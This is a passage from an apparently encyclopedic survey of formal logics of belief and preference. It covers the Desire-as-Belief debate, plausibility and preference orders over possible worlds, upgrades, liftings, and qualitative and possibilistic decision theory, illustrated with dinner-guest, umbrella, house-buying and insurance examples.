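where G is the proposition that the world is good. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the Desire-as-Belief thesis implies an equation of this form. It would be trivially good for something good to happen, so a rational agent gives G a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. Campbell derives the equation from this, Jeffrey's averaging rule and Invariance. He concludes that a belief that A is good is really a conditional belief, already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it. Lewis's proof would then beg the question by treating A and A° as logically separate.

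But the three-world case also counts against this equation. If G is true in world 1 and false in world 2, ruling out world 2 makes P(G | A) equal to 1, and ruling out world 1 makes it 0. No fixed set of worlds A° can have a probability equal to P(G | A) in both cases. In 1976 Lewis published a general argument that no proposition's probability can always equal a conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that its soundness is controversial. Still, if propositions are sets of worlds, Campbell's proposal saves the equation only if "A is good" does not express a fixed proposition.

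Campbell also discusses an earlier suggestion by Huw Price, that the desirability of A equals the probability of A° given A. Lewis thought this reduced to the thesis V(A) = P(G | A), which he called Desire by Necessity. He did not try to refute it, but said it was "not the right form" of anti-Humeanism, because it gives all rational agents the same ultimate standard of value. Campbell answers that G could differ from one agent to another. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that this thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

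Bradley and Stefánsson keep a version of Desire-as-Belief with many levels of goodness, in which the desirability of A is the probability-weighted average of the degrees to which A might be good. They avoid Lewis's 1976 argument by letting the contents of goodness propositions change as the agent learns. They need the same device for Broome's formula, because learning A does not change probabilities conditional on A, and the formula would otherwise restore Invariance. In the survival example, the worlds in which the agent lives move from level 500 to level 0 once she is certain to live, so the proposition she must believe for her belief to match her desire also changes. This version therefore does not give anti-Humeans a single lasting belief about what is good that could account for a desire through all such changes.

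## How can one ordering of possible worlds represent either belief or preference?

Belief and preference may share a structure even if no single belief about what is good can match a desire through every change of evidence. Logicians model both with a preorder of possible worlds, and many principles hold whichever one the order represents. This has let them reuse definitions and proofs from one subject in the other. The resemblance has limits, though, and an agent that used the same order for both would believe whatever it wanted to be true.

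### Four worlds and two readings

A host is expecting a dinner guest, who may arrive on time or late and may or may not call beforehand. Her order ranks the four worlds like this, with the highest first:

| World | Arrival | Call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | No |
| 2 | On time | Yes |
| 3 | Late | Yes |
| 4 | Late | No |

Suppose first that this is her plausibility order. Under the definition in van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences* (2010), she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that her knowledge leaves open. World 1 is the single most plausible world, so she believes that the guest will be on time and won't call. She doesn't know this, because she hasn't ruled out the other three worlds.

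She believes B conditional on A if B is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true. World 3 is the most plausible world where the guest is late, and he calls in that world, so conditional on his being late, she believes that he will call.

Now suppose that the table shows her preference order. A proposition is ideal if it is true in all the best worlds, and ideal given A if it is true in all the best worlds among those where A is true. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses this definition for what ought to be the case. Van Benthem and Liu describe it as working "much like belief". Ideally the guest is on time and doesn't call, since the host is busy cooking. But if he is late, he ought to call.

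A conditional belief differs from a belief in an if-sentence. In classical logic, "if he is late, he won't call" is true in every world where he is on time. The host believes he will be on time, so she believes this sentence, even though she expects a call if he is late. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, distinguish "if A, normally B" from "normally, if A then B" for this reason. The second can be true just because A is normally false, and then it gives no guidance about the exceptional case where A is true. Obligations need the same distinction, since a late guest can't excuse his silence by pointing out that the classical if-sentence is true in the ideal world, where he is on time.

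### The logic they share

Let A ⇒ B mean that B is true in all the highest worlds where A is true. The following rules hold for every preorder of finitely many worlds:

- A ⇒ A.
- If A ⇒ B, then A ⇒ (B or C).
- If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ (B and C).
- If A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A or B) ⇒ C.
- If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A and B) ⇒ C.

According to van Benthem and Liu, these rules and ordinary propositional logic are enough to derive every valid principle of conditional belief. None of the rules involves plausibility or goodness, so they also hold for conditional ideals, for the same reasons. The last rule, for example, holds because if B is true in all the highest A-worlds, discarding the A-worlds where B is false removes none of the highest ones. The highest worlds therefore remain the same, and C is still true in them.

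The host's order illustrates the fourth rule. If the guest is late, he calls, and trivially, if he calls, he calls. So if he is late or calls, he calls. The highest of the three worlds in which he is late or calls is world 2, and he calls in that world.

In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, but here A ⇒ B does not guarantee that (A and C) ⇒ B. For example, the host believes that the guest won't call, but conditional on his being late, she believes that he will. We would expect belief to behave this way. In Kraus and colleagues' example, someone who learns that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

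Some deontic logicians have counted the missing rule as a defect, but Van Benthem and Liu think obligations should lack it, because new facts can change which worlds are the best available. A puzzle James Forrester published in 1984 supports their view. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but if he does murder him, the law requires him to do it gently. Ranking no murder above gentle murder, and gentle murder above violent murder, yields both obligations. If we could freely add conditions, the first obligation would imply that, given that Smith murders Jones, he ought not to murder Jones. This contradicts A ⇒ A, because Smith can't both murder Jones and not murder him in the same world.

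The definition of belief must be changed if there are infinitely many worlds. Halpern (1997), in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, considers a series of worlds, each more likely than the one before. No world is the most likely, so every proposition is trivially true in all the most likely worlds, and the agent would believe contradictions. In a revised definition that goes back to David Lewis, A ⇒ B means that from any A-world we can reach an A-world at least as high, beyond which every A-world is a B-world. In *For Better or for Worse*, van Benthem (2008) credits the computer scientist Craig Boutilier with expressing conditionals in this way, using only simple operators such as "in some world at least as high" and "in every world at least as high". These operators, too, can describe an order of either likelihood or preference.

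### One structure, several meanings

Different fields adopted the structure for different purposes. In 1969 Bengt Hansson interpreted conditional obligation as truth in the most ideal worlds that meet the condition. Van Benthem and Liu trace the idea behind this to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that an obligatory act is one that leaves more good or less evil in the world than any alternative would. Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals ranked worlds by how close they are to the actual one. On this theory, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if they topple over in the closest worlds where they have no tails.

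Computer scientists then used orders of worlds to model conclusions that new information can overturn. Yoav Shoham proposed models in which a reasoner draws conclusions from the "preferable" worlds that fit the premises. Here "preferable" means more normal in the reasoner's view, so a reasoner can conclude that a bird flies without wanting it to.

Kraus and colleagues worked out which rules of inference such models support. Their central system matches part of a conditional logic that John Burgess and Frank Veltman had studied. But they say the link is mainly formal, because the two conditionals have different meanings. A counterfactual is about what would be true if the world were as much as possible like the actual one, whereas their conditional is about what a reasoner may plausibly conclude. Similarly, belief and preference can share a logic and still be different attitudes, just as length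 and weight are different quantities even though both add by the same rules.

Halpern lists four ways to read the order: by how desirable, normal, close to actuality, or likely each world is. He chooses likelihood. When there are finitely many worlds, he calls A more likely than B if for every B-world there is a more likely A-world. He shows that B is true in all the most likely A-worlds exactly when "A and B" is more likely than "A and not B", or A is impossible. For the host, "late and calls" is more likely than "late and doesn't call", which gives the same conditional belief as before. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, start from comparisons of this kind. Their agent believes A if it knows that A is more plausible than not-A, which is often equivalent to A being true in the most plausible worlds.

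In *Modal Logic for Belief and Preference Change*, Girard (2008) first built a general "order logic" and then interpreted it. One of his diagrams can be read in two ways. If height means plausibility, the agent believes A. If height means goodness, the agent prefers A to B, because every A-world is better than every B-world. Girard doesn't require the order to be total, because being unable to compare two worlds differs from ranking them equally, both in belief and in preference.

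### Trusted news and accepted commands

The parallel between belief and preference extends to how the ordering changes. Suppose the table is again the host's plausibility order, and a neighbour whom she trusts, though not completely, tells her that the guest is running late. One way to model her response is a radical upgrade, which moves every world where the guest is late above every world where he is on time and keeps the order within each group. The new order is 3, 4, 1, 2, so she now believes that he will be late and will call.

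The upgrade deletes no worlds, so she can change her mind again. If the neighbour corrects himself and says that the guest is on time after all, a second upgrade restores the original order. Information that she treats as certain instead deletes the worlds that conflict with it. Van Eijck (2008) points out in *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision* that an agent who received first p and then not-p as certain information would end up with inconsistent knowledge.

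Now suppose the table shows the guest's preferences, and the host asks him to come late because her oven has broken. If he accepts the request, the same upgrade gives the same new order, 3, 4, 1, 2. He now ranks being late above being on time, and he still thinks a late guest should call. *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2007) compares the command "See to it that A!" with the statement "Normally A". Accepting either demotes the worlds where A is false without deleting them.

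An agent's conditional attitudes already determine the effects of a radical upgrade. If A and B are plain facts about the world, and A is possible, then after an upgrade with A she believes B exactly when she previously believed B conditional on A. The host believed that her guest would call if he was late, so when she hears that he is late, she expects a call. Likewise, after someone accepts the command A, what is ideal is whatever was already ideal given A.

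Another possible response is a conservative upgrade with "late", which moves only the highest late world to the top and gives the order 3, 1, 2, 4. The host again believes that the guest is late and will call. But if she then supposes that no call comes, the two upgrades lead to different beliefs. She still thinks him late after the radical upgrade, because world 4 is above world 1. After the conservative upgrade, world 1 is above world 4, so she thinks he is on time. Similarly, if the guest's phone battery dies, he still ranks coming late above coming on time after the radical upgrade, but not after the conservative one.

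Van Benthem and Liu describe an even weaker change, called a suggestion, which removes any preference for not-A over A but adds nothing. After a friend suggests a trip, someone who was indifferent between going and staying at home will prefer to go, while someone who couldn't compare the two still can't. The suggestion that our guest come late removes his preference for being on time but leaves him without a preference between any on-time world and any late one, so the order is no longer total. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these operations is the right response. That depends on how far the host trusts the neighbour, or how much authority the guest grants the host.

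### Priorities behind the order

An ordering of worlds doesn't show why one world ranks above another. Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu therefore start with a list of criteria in order of importance. To compare two worlds, we go down the list to the first criterion that only one of them meets, and the world that meets it ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who compares houses by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. If two houses are both cheap and of poor quality, she prefers the one in the better neighbourhood.

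Two criteria are enough to produce the host's order. The first is that the guest is on time, and the second is that he calls if and only if he is late. World 1 meets both, world 2 only the first, world 3 only the second, and world 4 neither. As preferences, the criteria could be the host's wishes or the rules of the house. As beliefs, they could be expectations, with the firmest first, or reports, with the most reliable source first. The order of the criteria is not a preference between them. Van Benthem remarks that he doesn't prefer the safety of a car to its sleek design, but considers safety more essential.

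A priority graph generalises such lists by allowing criteria with no order of importance between them. World x ranks at least as high as world y if, for every criterion that y meets and x doesn't, x meets some more important criterion that y doesn't. If neither of the host's criteria were more important than the other, world 1 would still be at the top and world 4 at the bottom, but worlds 2 and 3 would be incomparable.

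Liu proved a representation theorem, which is that a relation between worlds is a preorder if and only if some priority graph produces it. To construct a graph for a preorder, we can group the worlds that rank equally, treat membership in each group as a criterion, and make the criteria for higher groups more important. For the host, this gives the list "world 1, world 2, world 3, world 4".

The theorem therefore guarantees that every preorder has some criteria that fit it, but not that the agent uses them. Van Benthem and Liu say that such criteria may be a rationalisation, or reasons that an observer postulates to explain someone's preferences. The host's two criteria and the list of four worlds produce the same order, so we can't tell from her order alone which she has in mind.

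The difference matters once the criteria change. Suppose the host stops caring whether the guest is on time. Deleting this criterion leaves only the rule about calling, so worlds 1 and 3 tie at the top and worlds 2 and 4 tie at the bottom. But deleting the first criterion from the list of four worlds gives the order 2, 3, 4, 1, which puts the former best world last. Both cases start from the same order of worlds, so that order alone can't determine the new one.

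Adding a criterion at the top is simpler, because it always has the same effect as a radical upgrade. If "the guest is late" becomes the host's most important criterion, her order becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, as it did after the neighbour's message.

### From worlds to propositions

Comparing two propositions requires a lifting. Suppose we want to know whether "the guest doesn't call" ranks at least as high as "the guest calls". He calls in worlds 2 and 3 but not in worlds 1 and 4. In the table, A is the proposition we are testing as the higher one.

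| A ranks at least as high as B if... | "No call" over "call"? | "Call" over "no call"? |
|---|---|---|
| every A-world is at least as high as every B-world | No | No |
| for every B-world, some A-world is at least as high | Yes | No |
| every A-world is at least as high as some B-world | No | Yes |
| some A-world is at least as high as some B-world | Yes | Yes |

When the order is total and there are finitely many worlds, the second rule compares the highest worlds of A and B, and the third compares their lowest. Someone who hopes for the best result will rank "no call" higher, and someone who wants to avoid the worst will rank "call" higher. The fourth rule is so weak that it often holds in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a stricter rule that combines the second and third. Under this rule, which Chenwei Shi and a co-author studied in 2021, neither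 "no call" nor "call" ranks at least as high as the other.

Stating these rules in words is safest, because authors use the same symbols in opposite directions. Van Eijck treats better worlds as smaller. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M*, which defines eight liftings, larger worlds are more preferred, but in the encyclopedia's plausibility models, smaller worlds are more plausible.

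For belief, there is a good reason to choose the second rule in a strict form that requires the A-world to be higher: Halpern showed that it agrees with conditional belief. No lifting is as well justified for preference. Van Benthem notes that a player choosing between two moves in a game may reasonably compare the best result each could bring, or look for a move whose worst result beats the other's best. He suspects that the lack of a single answer is a feature of preference, not a failure of the theory. Jon Doyle, Shoham and Michael Wellman used the first rule in a logic of desire, but according to Halpern they recognised that it was too demanding to make many important distinctions.

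### What "or" does to belief and desire

The choice of lifting matters most for propositions of the form "A or B". Friedman and Halpern require every plausibility measure to rank a proposition at least as high as any more specific one, because the broader proposition is true in all the same worlds and perhaps others. Desirability doesn't meet this requirement. For the student waiting for her exam result, "I pass" is more desirable than "I pass or fail", although it is more specific.

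Some measures make "A or B" exactly as plausible as the more plausible of the two. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed one that gives each world a degree of surprise, with 0 for the least surprising worlds. A proposition is only as surprising as the least surprising world in which it is true. If the host gives worlds 1 to 4 the degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3, the guest being late would surprise her to degree 2, the same as his being late and calling. The possibility that he is late and doesn't call makes no difference because it is less plausible.

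The chance that a late guest would call affects how bad his lateness is, just as the walker's chance of having no umbrella affected how bad rain was. The desirability of his being late lies between the desirability of his being late and calling and that of his being late without calling. It equals the first only if she is certain that a late guest would call.

Probability differs from a plausibility order because the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up. Halpern points out that on his definition, if A is more likely than each of several alternatives, it is also more likely than all of them together, however many there are. Suppose the host gives the guest a probability of 0.2 of arriving on time and considers ten mutually exclusive mishaps that could delay him, each with a probability of 0.08. Being on time is more probable than any one mishap, but the mishaps have a combined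 probability of 0.8, so ranking these propositions by probability would violate Halpern's definition. He suggests that "more likely" in his logic may mean "much more likely".

The rule that compares only the highest worlds can also make sense for preference, if the agent can choose which possibility comes true. A guest who knows he will be late and has a working phone can treat lateness as no worse than lateness with a call, because he can make the call. The host can't make it for him, so she has to consider both the possibility that he calls and the possibility that he doesn't. Belief involves no such choice, because wanting him to call doesn't make it more plausible that he will.

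### Evidence and the danger of a single order

The two orders are also judged by different standards. Suppose the guest rings the bell exactly on time. If the host's plausibility order had put a late world at the top, she was wrong. If her preference order had put a late world at the top because her oven was broken, she may be annoyed but has made no mistake. A radical upgrade also needs a different justification in each case. The neighbour's message gives the host a reason to change her beliefs if the neighbour is a reliable witness, while the host's request gives the guest a reason to change his preferences if he accepts that she may decide when dinner starts.

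A preference order can also include worlds that the agent knows are not actual. Van Benthem mentions someone who would rather march in the Roman army than be a peaceful academic, and knows that this can't happen. That person's regret is intelligible, but it would not be intelligible for them to believe they were marching in the Roman army while knowing they weren't.

In one of van Eijck's logics, an agent believes whatever is true in all the most preferred worlds. If the same order also ranks worlds by how good they are, the agent always believes that it is in one of the best worlds it considers possible. As van Eijck puts it, "one can never believe one is in a bad situation", which he treats as a comforting thought. Van Benthem says that, "except for very wishful thinkers", preference and plausibility are different.

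The same wishfulness would affect the agent's conditional beliefs and its responses to news. If the host had only one order, she would be sure that the guest would be on time, because that is what she wants. When eight o'clock passed without him, she would assume that he had tried to call, because she prefers the late worlds in which he did. If the neighbour told her that the guest was late before she had seen for herself, the radical upgrade would raise the late worlds in her only order, so she would also come to want him to be late. And if she accepted a request to make sure he was late, she would immediately believe that he would be.

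These consequences arise only if the same order represents both what the agent believes and what she wants. They don't count against van Eijck's logic as a theory of belief, because his "preference" can mean plausibility, as it does for Shoham. In the dinner example, one order seemed natural for both only because the guest usually does what the host wants. If the guest were less reliable, the host's preference order could still be 1, 2, 3, 4 while her plausibility order was 4, 3, 1, 2. A logic needs both orders to represent a host who fears that the guest will be late and not call.

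## How do logics combine a plausibility order with a preference order?

The host who fears that her guest will be late and won't call puts the same world at the top of her plausibility order and at the bottom of her preference order. A two-order model, which puts both orders on the same set of worlds, can represent this. The plausibility order determines what she believes, as before. What she wants is harder to define, because what it is sensible to want often depends on what is likely to happen. Logicians have proposed several definitions.

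*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier 1994) uses such models to help artificial agents act on a user's wishes. A user can easily tell a robot that she prefers coffee to tea, but few users could supply a full set of probabilities and utilities. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million possible worlds, and Boutilier notes that measuring the utilities alone would take at least as many questions as there are worlds. His models therefore contain only the two orders, both total. He calls the plausibility order "normality", as do several later authors.

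### Goals that allow for what will probably happen

Boutilier describes a commuter who likes to drive to work when it rains and doesn't want an umbrella when he drives. The commuter also says, "I want my umbrella if it's raining." This is false under the previous section's definition of a conditional ideal, because in the best rainy worlds he drives and has no umbrella. But he usually can't drive, so in the most plausible rainy worlds he walks. His remark makes sense if it is about those worlds, because he has an umbrella in the best of them.

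This suggests using two filters to find the agent's goals given A. We take the worlds where A is true, keep the most plausible, and then keep the best of those. B is an ideal goal given A if B is true in every remaining world. The plausibility filter has to come first. If we started with the best rainy worlds, we would keep only those where the commuter drives, and filtering them by plausibility could not restore the worlds where he walks.

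A second example of Boutilier's exposes a peculiarity of the rule. It is cloudy, and clouds usually bring rain. The agent ranks the possibilities like this, with the best first:

1. No rain, no umbrella
2. Rain, with an umbrella
3. No rain, with an umbrella
4. Rain, no umbrella

It rains in the most plausible cloudy worlds, and the best of those is the one where the agent has an umbrella, so the rule makes having an umbrella an ideal goal. Aiming for the best of all cloudy worlds would be worse, because the agent would leave the umbrella at home and rely on it not raining.

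Unfortunately, rain is an ideal goal too, since it rains in all of the most plausible cloudy worlds. More generally, everything an agent believes given A is also one of its ideal goals given A. Boutilier recognizes that ideal goals ignore what the agent is able to do, and he defines a more realistic kind of goal that takes a simple form of ability into account. A robot can fetch an umbrella but can't change the weather, so only fetching the umbrella is worth giving it as a task.

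Another difficulty is that users state only a few preferences, which leaves most of the preference order open. Suppose a user has told a robot only that blemished parts should be painted, and the robot finds a blemished part bound for a certain warehouse. It can't infer that this part should be painted, because conditional goals allow exceptions and parts for that warehouse might be an exception. Boutilier fills the gap by assuming that every world ranks as high as the stated preferences permit. The warehouse then makes no difference, and the robot should paint the part. He admits that the assumption doesn't always work. If a user wants both coffee and a newspaper, but there is no coffee, it doesn't follow that she still wants the newspaper.

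### Wanting what one does not expect

Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, kept the two orders but interpreted desires differently. In their logic, an agent desires B given A if the agent prefers the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true to the most plausible worlds where A is true and B is false. The agent compares how each alternative would normally turn out.

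Each side of the comparison may contain several worlds, so the rule also needs a lifting from worlds to sets of worlds. In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre consider three familiar liftings, which compare the best worlds on each side, the worst worlds on each side, or, in the strictest version, every world on one side with every world on the other.

We can apply this to the cloudy day, assuming that having an umbrella is as plausible as not having one. The most plausible worlds without rain are then the first and third in the list, and the most plausible worlds with rain are the second and fourth. The best dry world is better than the best rainy one, and the worst dry world is better than the worst rainy one, so on either of the first two liftings the agent wants it not to rain. On the strictest lifting, the agent has no preference either way, because getting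 rained on with an umbrella ranks above carrying one for nothing.

| On a cloudy day | Having an umbrella | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutilier's rule | Goal | Goal | Not a goal |
| Lang and colleagues' rule, comparing best with best or worst with worst | Desired | Not desired | Desired |

The rules give different results for rain because the agent already believes that it will rain. Boutilier's first filter removes every dry world, leaving nothing to compare with the rainy ones. Lang and colleagues' rule goes further down the plausibility order to reach the most plausible dry worlds. The rules give the same result for the umbrella because the agent has no belief about whether it will have one. Some of the most plausible cloudy worlds contain an umbrella and some don't, so both rules compare the same worlds.

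Lang and van der Torre state more generally that, for a given lifting, the two approaches coincide whenever the agent believes neither B nor its negation given A. Their formulation of Boutilier's approach requires both sides of a comparison to contain at least one world. This removes the unwanted goal of rain but doesn't restore the wish for dry weather, so an agent that expects rain has no preference about rain.

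Lang and colleagues' rule is the more natural account of desire. People often want things they don't expect, and the host still wants her guest to be punctual even though she thinks he won't be. The difference matters less for decisions, because someone who is still deliberating usually has no settled belief about what she will do, and the two rules then give the same result.

### A better world that is also plausible

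A simpler approach than either rule combines two existing operators of modal logic, one for "in all the most plausible worlds" and another for "in some world at least as good as this one". An agent then prefers B to A if she believes that, if A is true, B is true in some world at least as good. Liu (2008) examines this definition in *Changing for the Better* and finds it too weak for many purposes.

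Suppose a commuter is choosing between the bus and the train on the day of a rail strike. She considers three possibilities:

| | Plausible? | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fast train | No | 8:30 |
| Bus | Yes | 9:00 |
| Slow train | Yes | 10:00 |

She wants to arrive as early as possible. For every plausible world where she takes the bus, there is a better world where she takes the fast train, so by the simple definition she prefers the train to the bus. By the same definition she also prefers the bus to the train, because the bus is better than the slow train. Under this definition she is therefore indifferent, although everything she believes about today's service favours the bus.

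The problem is that only the starting world has to be plausible, while the better world can be arbitrarily implausible. Liu grants that this is reasonable in many cases, since people recognise that there are better worlds than those they consider likely. But for an agent she calls an "informational realist", the better world must also be one of the most plausible.

Liu therefore adds the intersection of the two orders, a relation that holds between two worlds when the second is at least as plausible and at least as good as the first. The new definition requires that every most plausible A-world be related to some B-world, which must then also be among the most plausible. The fast train therefore no longer counts, and the slow train isn't good enough, so the commuter doesn't prefer the train. She prefers the bus, because it is as plausible as the slow train and better.

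It is tempting to think that the old operators could express this if we combined them cleverly enough. Liu proves that they can't. Her proof compares two small models:

- In the first, a single train world is at least as plausible as the bus world and also at least as good.
- In the second, one train world is at least as plausible as the bus world but not as good, and another is at least as good but not as plausible.

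The old operators follow one order at a time. In both models, we can reach a train world from the bus world by moving to a world at least as plausible, or by moving to one at least as good. Every step in one model has a matching step in the other, however many steps we take, so every formula built from the old operators has the same truth value at both bus worlds. Yet only the first model contains a train world that is both plausible and good, so the intersection of the two orders needs its own operator. Van Benthem and Liu adopt this operator for the same reason, and suggest that we might read it as a kind of "wishful safe belief", where a safe belief is one that no true information could overturn.

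The new definition doesn't cover everything we mean by wanting. The host believes that her guest will be late and won't call, and she finds no other world as plausible. No on-time world is plausible enough to pass the test, so by this definition she doesn't prefer punctuality to lateness. The weaker definition, or the rule of Lang and colleagues, describes her better. The intersection suits an agent choosing among possibilities it considers plausible, while the weaker definition suits hope and regret.

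### Buying a house on incomplete information

So far both orders have ranked whole worlds, but beliefs can also affect a preference through the reasons behind it. Liu quotes the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's example of a person who prefers claret to hock because a doctor said claret is better for the stomach. This preference loses its basis if the doctor is wrong, whereas a preference based only on taste doesn't depend on the doctor.

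de Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, study preferences of the first kind. Alice, the house buyer from the previous section, ranks houses by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. A house counts as cheap if it is within her budget, and each of the other criteria is also a matter of yes or no. With full information, the first criterion that only one house meets decides. The question is what she should do when she only has beliefs about the houses, and there are properties about which she has no belief either way. de Jongh and Liu offer three answers, which they illustrate with three buyers who have the same priorities.

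Alice looks for the first criterion that she believes one house meets but doesn't believe the other meets. For her, having no information about a house is as bad as having bad news about it.

Bob is stricter and prefers one house to another only if he believes that the first meets a criterion and the second fails it. He moves on to the next criterion only if his beliefs about the two houses are the same on all the earlier ones. If he has no belief about whether one house meets an earlier criterion, he must have none about the other house either.

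Carol prefers one house to another if she believes it would rank higher with all the facts known. She doesn't compare her beliefs criterion by criterion.

Suppose there is a brick house and a wooden house, and the buyers gradually learn more about them:

| What the buyers believe | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brick house is cheap | Brick | No preference | No preference |
| Also, the brick house is well built and the wooden house is not | Brick | No preference | Brick |
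| Also, the wooden house is over budget | Brick | Brick | Brick |

Carol can choose the brick house in the second row even though she doesn't know what the wooden house costs. If the wooden house is over budget, the brick house is better on cost. If it is cheap, the houses tie on cost and the brick house is better on quality. Bob can't use this argument because he won't consider quality until he has settled cost.

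de Jongh and Liu show that whenever Bob's rule yields a preference, the other two rules yield the same one. Alice's rule is the only one that always ranks any two houses, if only as equal. Neither Alice's rule nor Carol's implies the other. The first row shows Alice preferring a house when Carol doesn't, and the reverse can happen when a buyer believes that one of two things is true without knowing which.

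The reverse case is bad for Alice. Suppose she has two surveyors' reports and believes that one is accurate, but can't tell which. In the first, only the brick house is cheap and both houses are badly built. In the second, neither house is cheap and only the brick house is well built. In both, the wooden house is in a nice neighbourhood and the brick house is in a poor one. The brick house wins on cost if the first report is right and on quality if the second is, so Carol chooses it.

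Alice doesn't believe that either house is cheap, since the reports disagree about the brick house and agree that the wooden one is over budget. For similar reasons, she doesn't believe that either is well built. She therefore decides by neighbourhood and prefers the wooden house. Yet her beliefs imply that the brick house is ahead on one of the first two criteria, which makes it better by her own priorities. She misses this because she checks one criterion at a time.

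Under all three rules, a buyer prefers one house to another exactly when she believes that she does. De Jongh and Liu welcome this because they regard preference, like belief, as a state of mind that a person has access to. She can still be wrong about which house is better. Carol can prefer the brick house and discover after moving in that it fails every criterion.

None of the three buyers takes account of how likely the facts are. Suppose a house scores 10 points for being cheap, 6 for being well built and 3 for being in a nice neighbourhood, so that cost matters more than the other two criteria together. The brick house is certainly cheap but fails the other two, so it scores 10. The wooden house is certainly well built and in a nice neighbourhood, and has a 90 per cent chance of being cheap, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 6 + 3 = 18. Expected utility therefore favours the wooden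 house, but if a 90 per cent chance isn't enough for the buyers to believe it is cheap, Alice chooses the brick house, and Bob and Carol have no preference.

### The insurance test

The rules that compare worlds have the same weakness, and insurance shows it most clearly. Suppose a homeowner has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and can insure against the loss for a premium of 5. To keep things simple, let her utility be equal to the money:

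| | No loss (99%) | Loss (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Don't buy | 0 | −1,000 | −10 |

An agent who maximises expected utility buys the policy. But if the homeowner's plausibility order ranks "no loss" above "loss", the most plausible world where she buys is worth −5, and the most plausible world where she doesn't is worth 0. Under the rule of Lang and colleagues, she therefore wants to be uninsured. The choice of lifting makes no difference, because only one world is compared on each side. Boutilier's rule gives the same result, because she hasn't decided yet. Van Benthem and Liu note that studies of rational play in games also have players compare moves by their most plausible consequences, so a player who does this will turn down the policy too.

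Whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on what is at stake and what protection costs, and a plausibility order includes neither. We could make the homeowner take the 1 per cent risk into account by putting "loss" and "no loss" on the same level and having her compare the worst worlds on each side. She would then buy the policy at a premium of 5, but also at a premium of 999, since −999 is still better than −1,000. And she would no longer believe that her house is safe.

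A different lifting or filter wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of a loss falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The expected utility of not buying is then −1, so the homeowner should decline the policy. But "no loss" is still more plausible than "loss", and she ranks the outcomes as before. Any rule that uses only the two orders therefore yields the same choice in both cases, which must be wrong in one of them.

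Boutilier treats the plausibility and preference scales as incomparable, because a user's statements reveal the structure of each ranking but not how the steps in one compare in size with the steps in the other. He shows how to express the strategy of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad and the strategy of choosing the act with the best possible outcome. An agent following the first strategy always buys insurance if the premium is less than the loss, while an agent following the second never does.

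*Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) adds degrees of desire and allows surprising worlds to count if they are extremely good or bad. To see how degrees could help, suppose the homeowner calculates only in powers of ten. A chance of 1 in 100 is two steps down and a loss of 1,000 is three steps up, so the net result is one step up, or about 10, which is more than the premium. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the steps cancel, leaving about 1, which is less than the premium. This rough arithmetic gives the right answer both times, but only because a step of surprise can offset a step of badness.

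### One scale for plausibility and preference

Possibilistic decision theory makes plausibility and preference comparable, without using probabilities, by measuring both on the same scale. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed it in the 1990s and developed it with several colleagues. It gives each state a degree of plausibility π, from 0 for impossible states to 1 for the most plausible, and each outcome a degree of satisfaction u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The numbers only mark positions on the scale, so the distances between them have no meaning, and 1 − π is the position that mirrors π.

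The theory has two formulas for the value of an act, one optimistic and one pessimistic:

Optimistic value = the maximum, over all states, of min(π(state), u(outcome in that state))

Pessimistic value = the minimum, over all states, of max(1 − π(state), u(outcome in that state))

An act has a high optimistic value if it has a good outcome in at least one plausible state. It has a high pessimistic value only if every state where it has a bad outcome is implausible. If all the states are fully plausible, the optimistic value ranks acts by their best outcome and the pessimistic value ranks them by their worst.

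For the homeowner, let a loss have a plausibility of 0.3, and let paying the premium have a satisfaction of 0.9:

| | No loss (π = 1) | Loss (π = 0.3) | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Don't buy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The pessimistic value of not buying is min(max(0, 1), max(0.7, 0)) = 0.7. A pessimistic homeowner therefore buys the policy, and an optimistic one doesn't. If the plausibility of a loss falls to 0.05, the pessimistic value of not buying rises to 0.95, and the pessimistic homeowner doesn't buy it either. Unlike the rules that use two separate orders, the pessimistic formula distinguishes the larger risk from the smaller one.

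The pessimist's decision compares a belief directly with a preference. The pessimist buys insurance exactly when the plausibility of a loss is above 0.1, which is how far paying the premium falls short of complete satisfaction. This comparison is meaningful only if plausibility and satisfaction share a scale. That is a strong assumption, because it is unclear what it would mean for a fire to be more plausible than a small bill is annoying.

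Dubois, Prade and two colleagues later studied what happens without it. If an agent has only separate orders, a natural rule is to prefer one act to another when the set of states where it does better is more plausible than the set where it does worse. Not buying insurance does better if there is no loss, which is the more plausible state, so an agent following this rule turns down the policy. They found that such purely ordinal methods either leave too many choices undecided or lead to overconfident ones.

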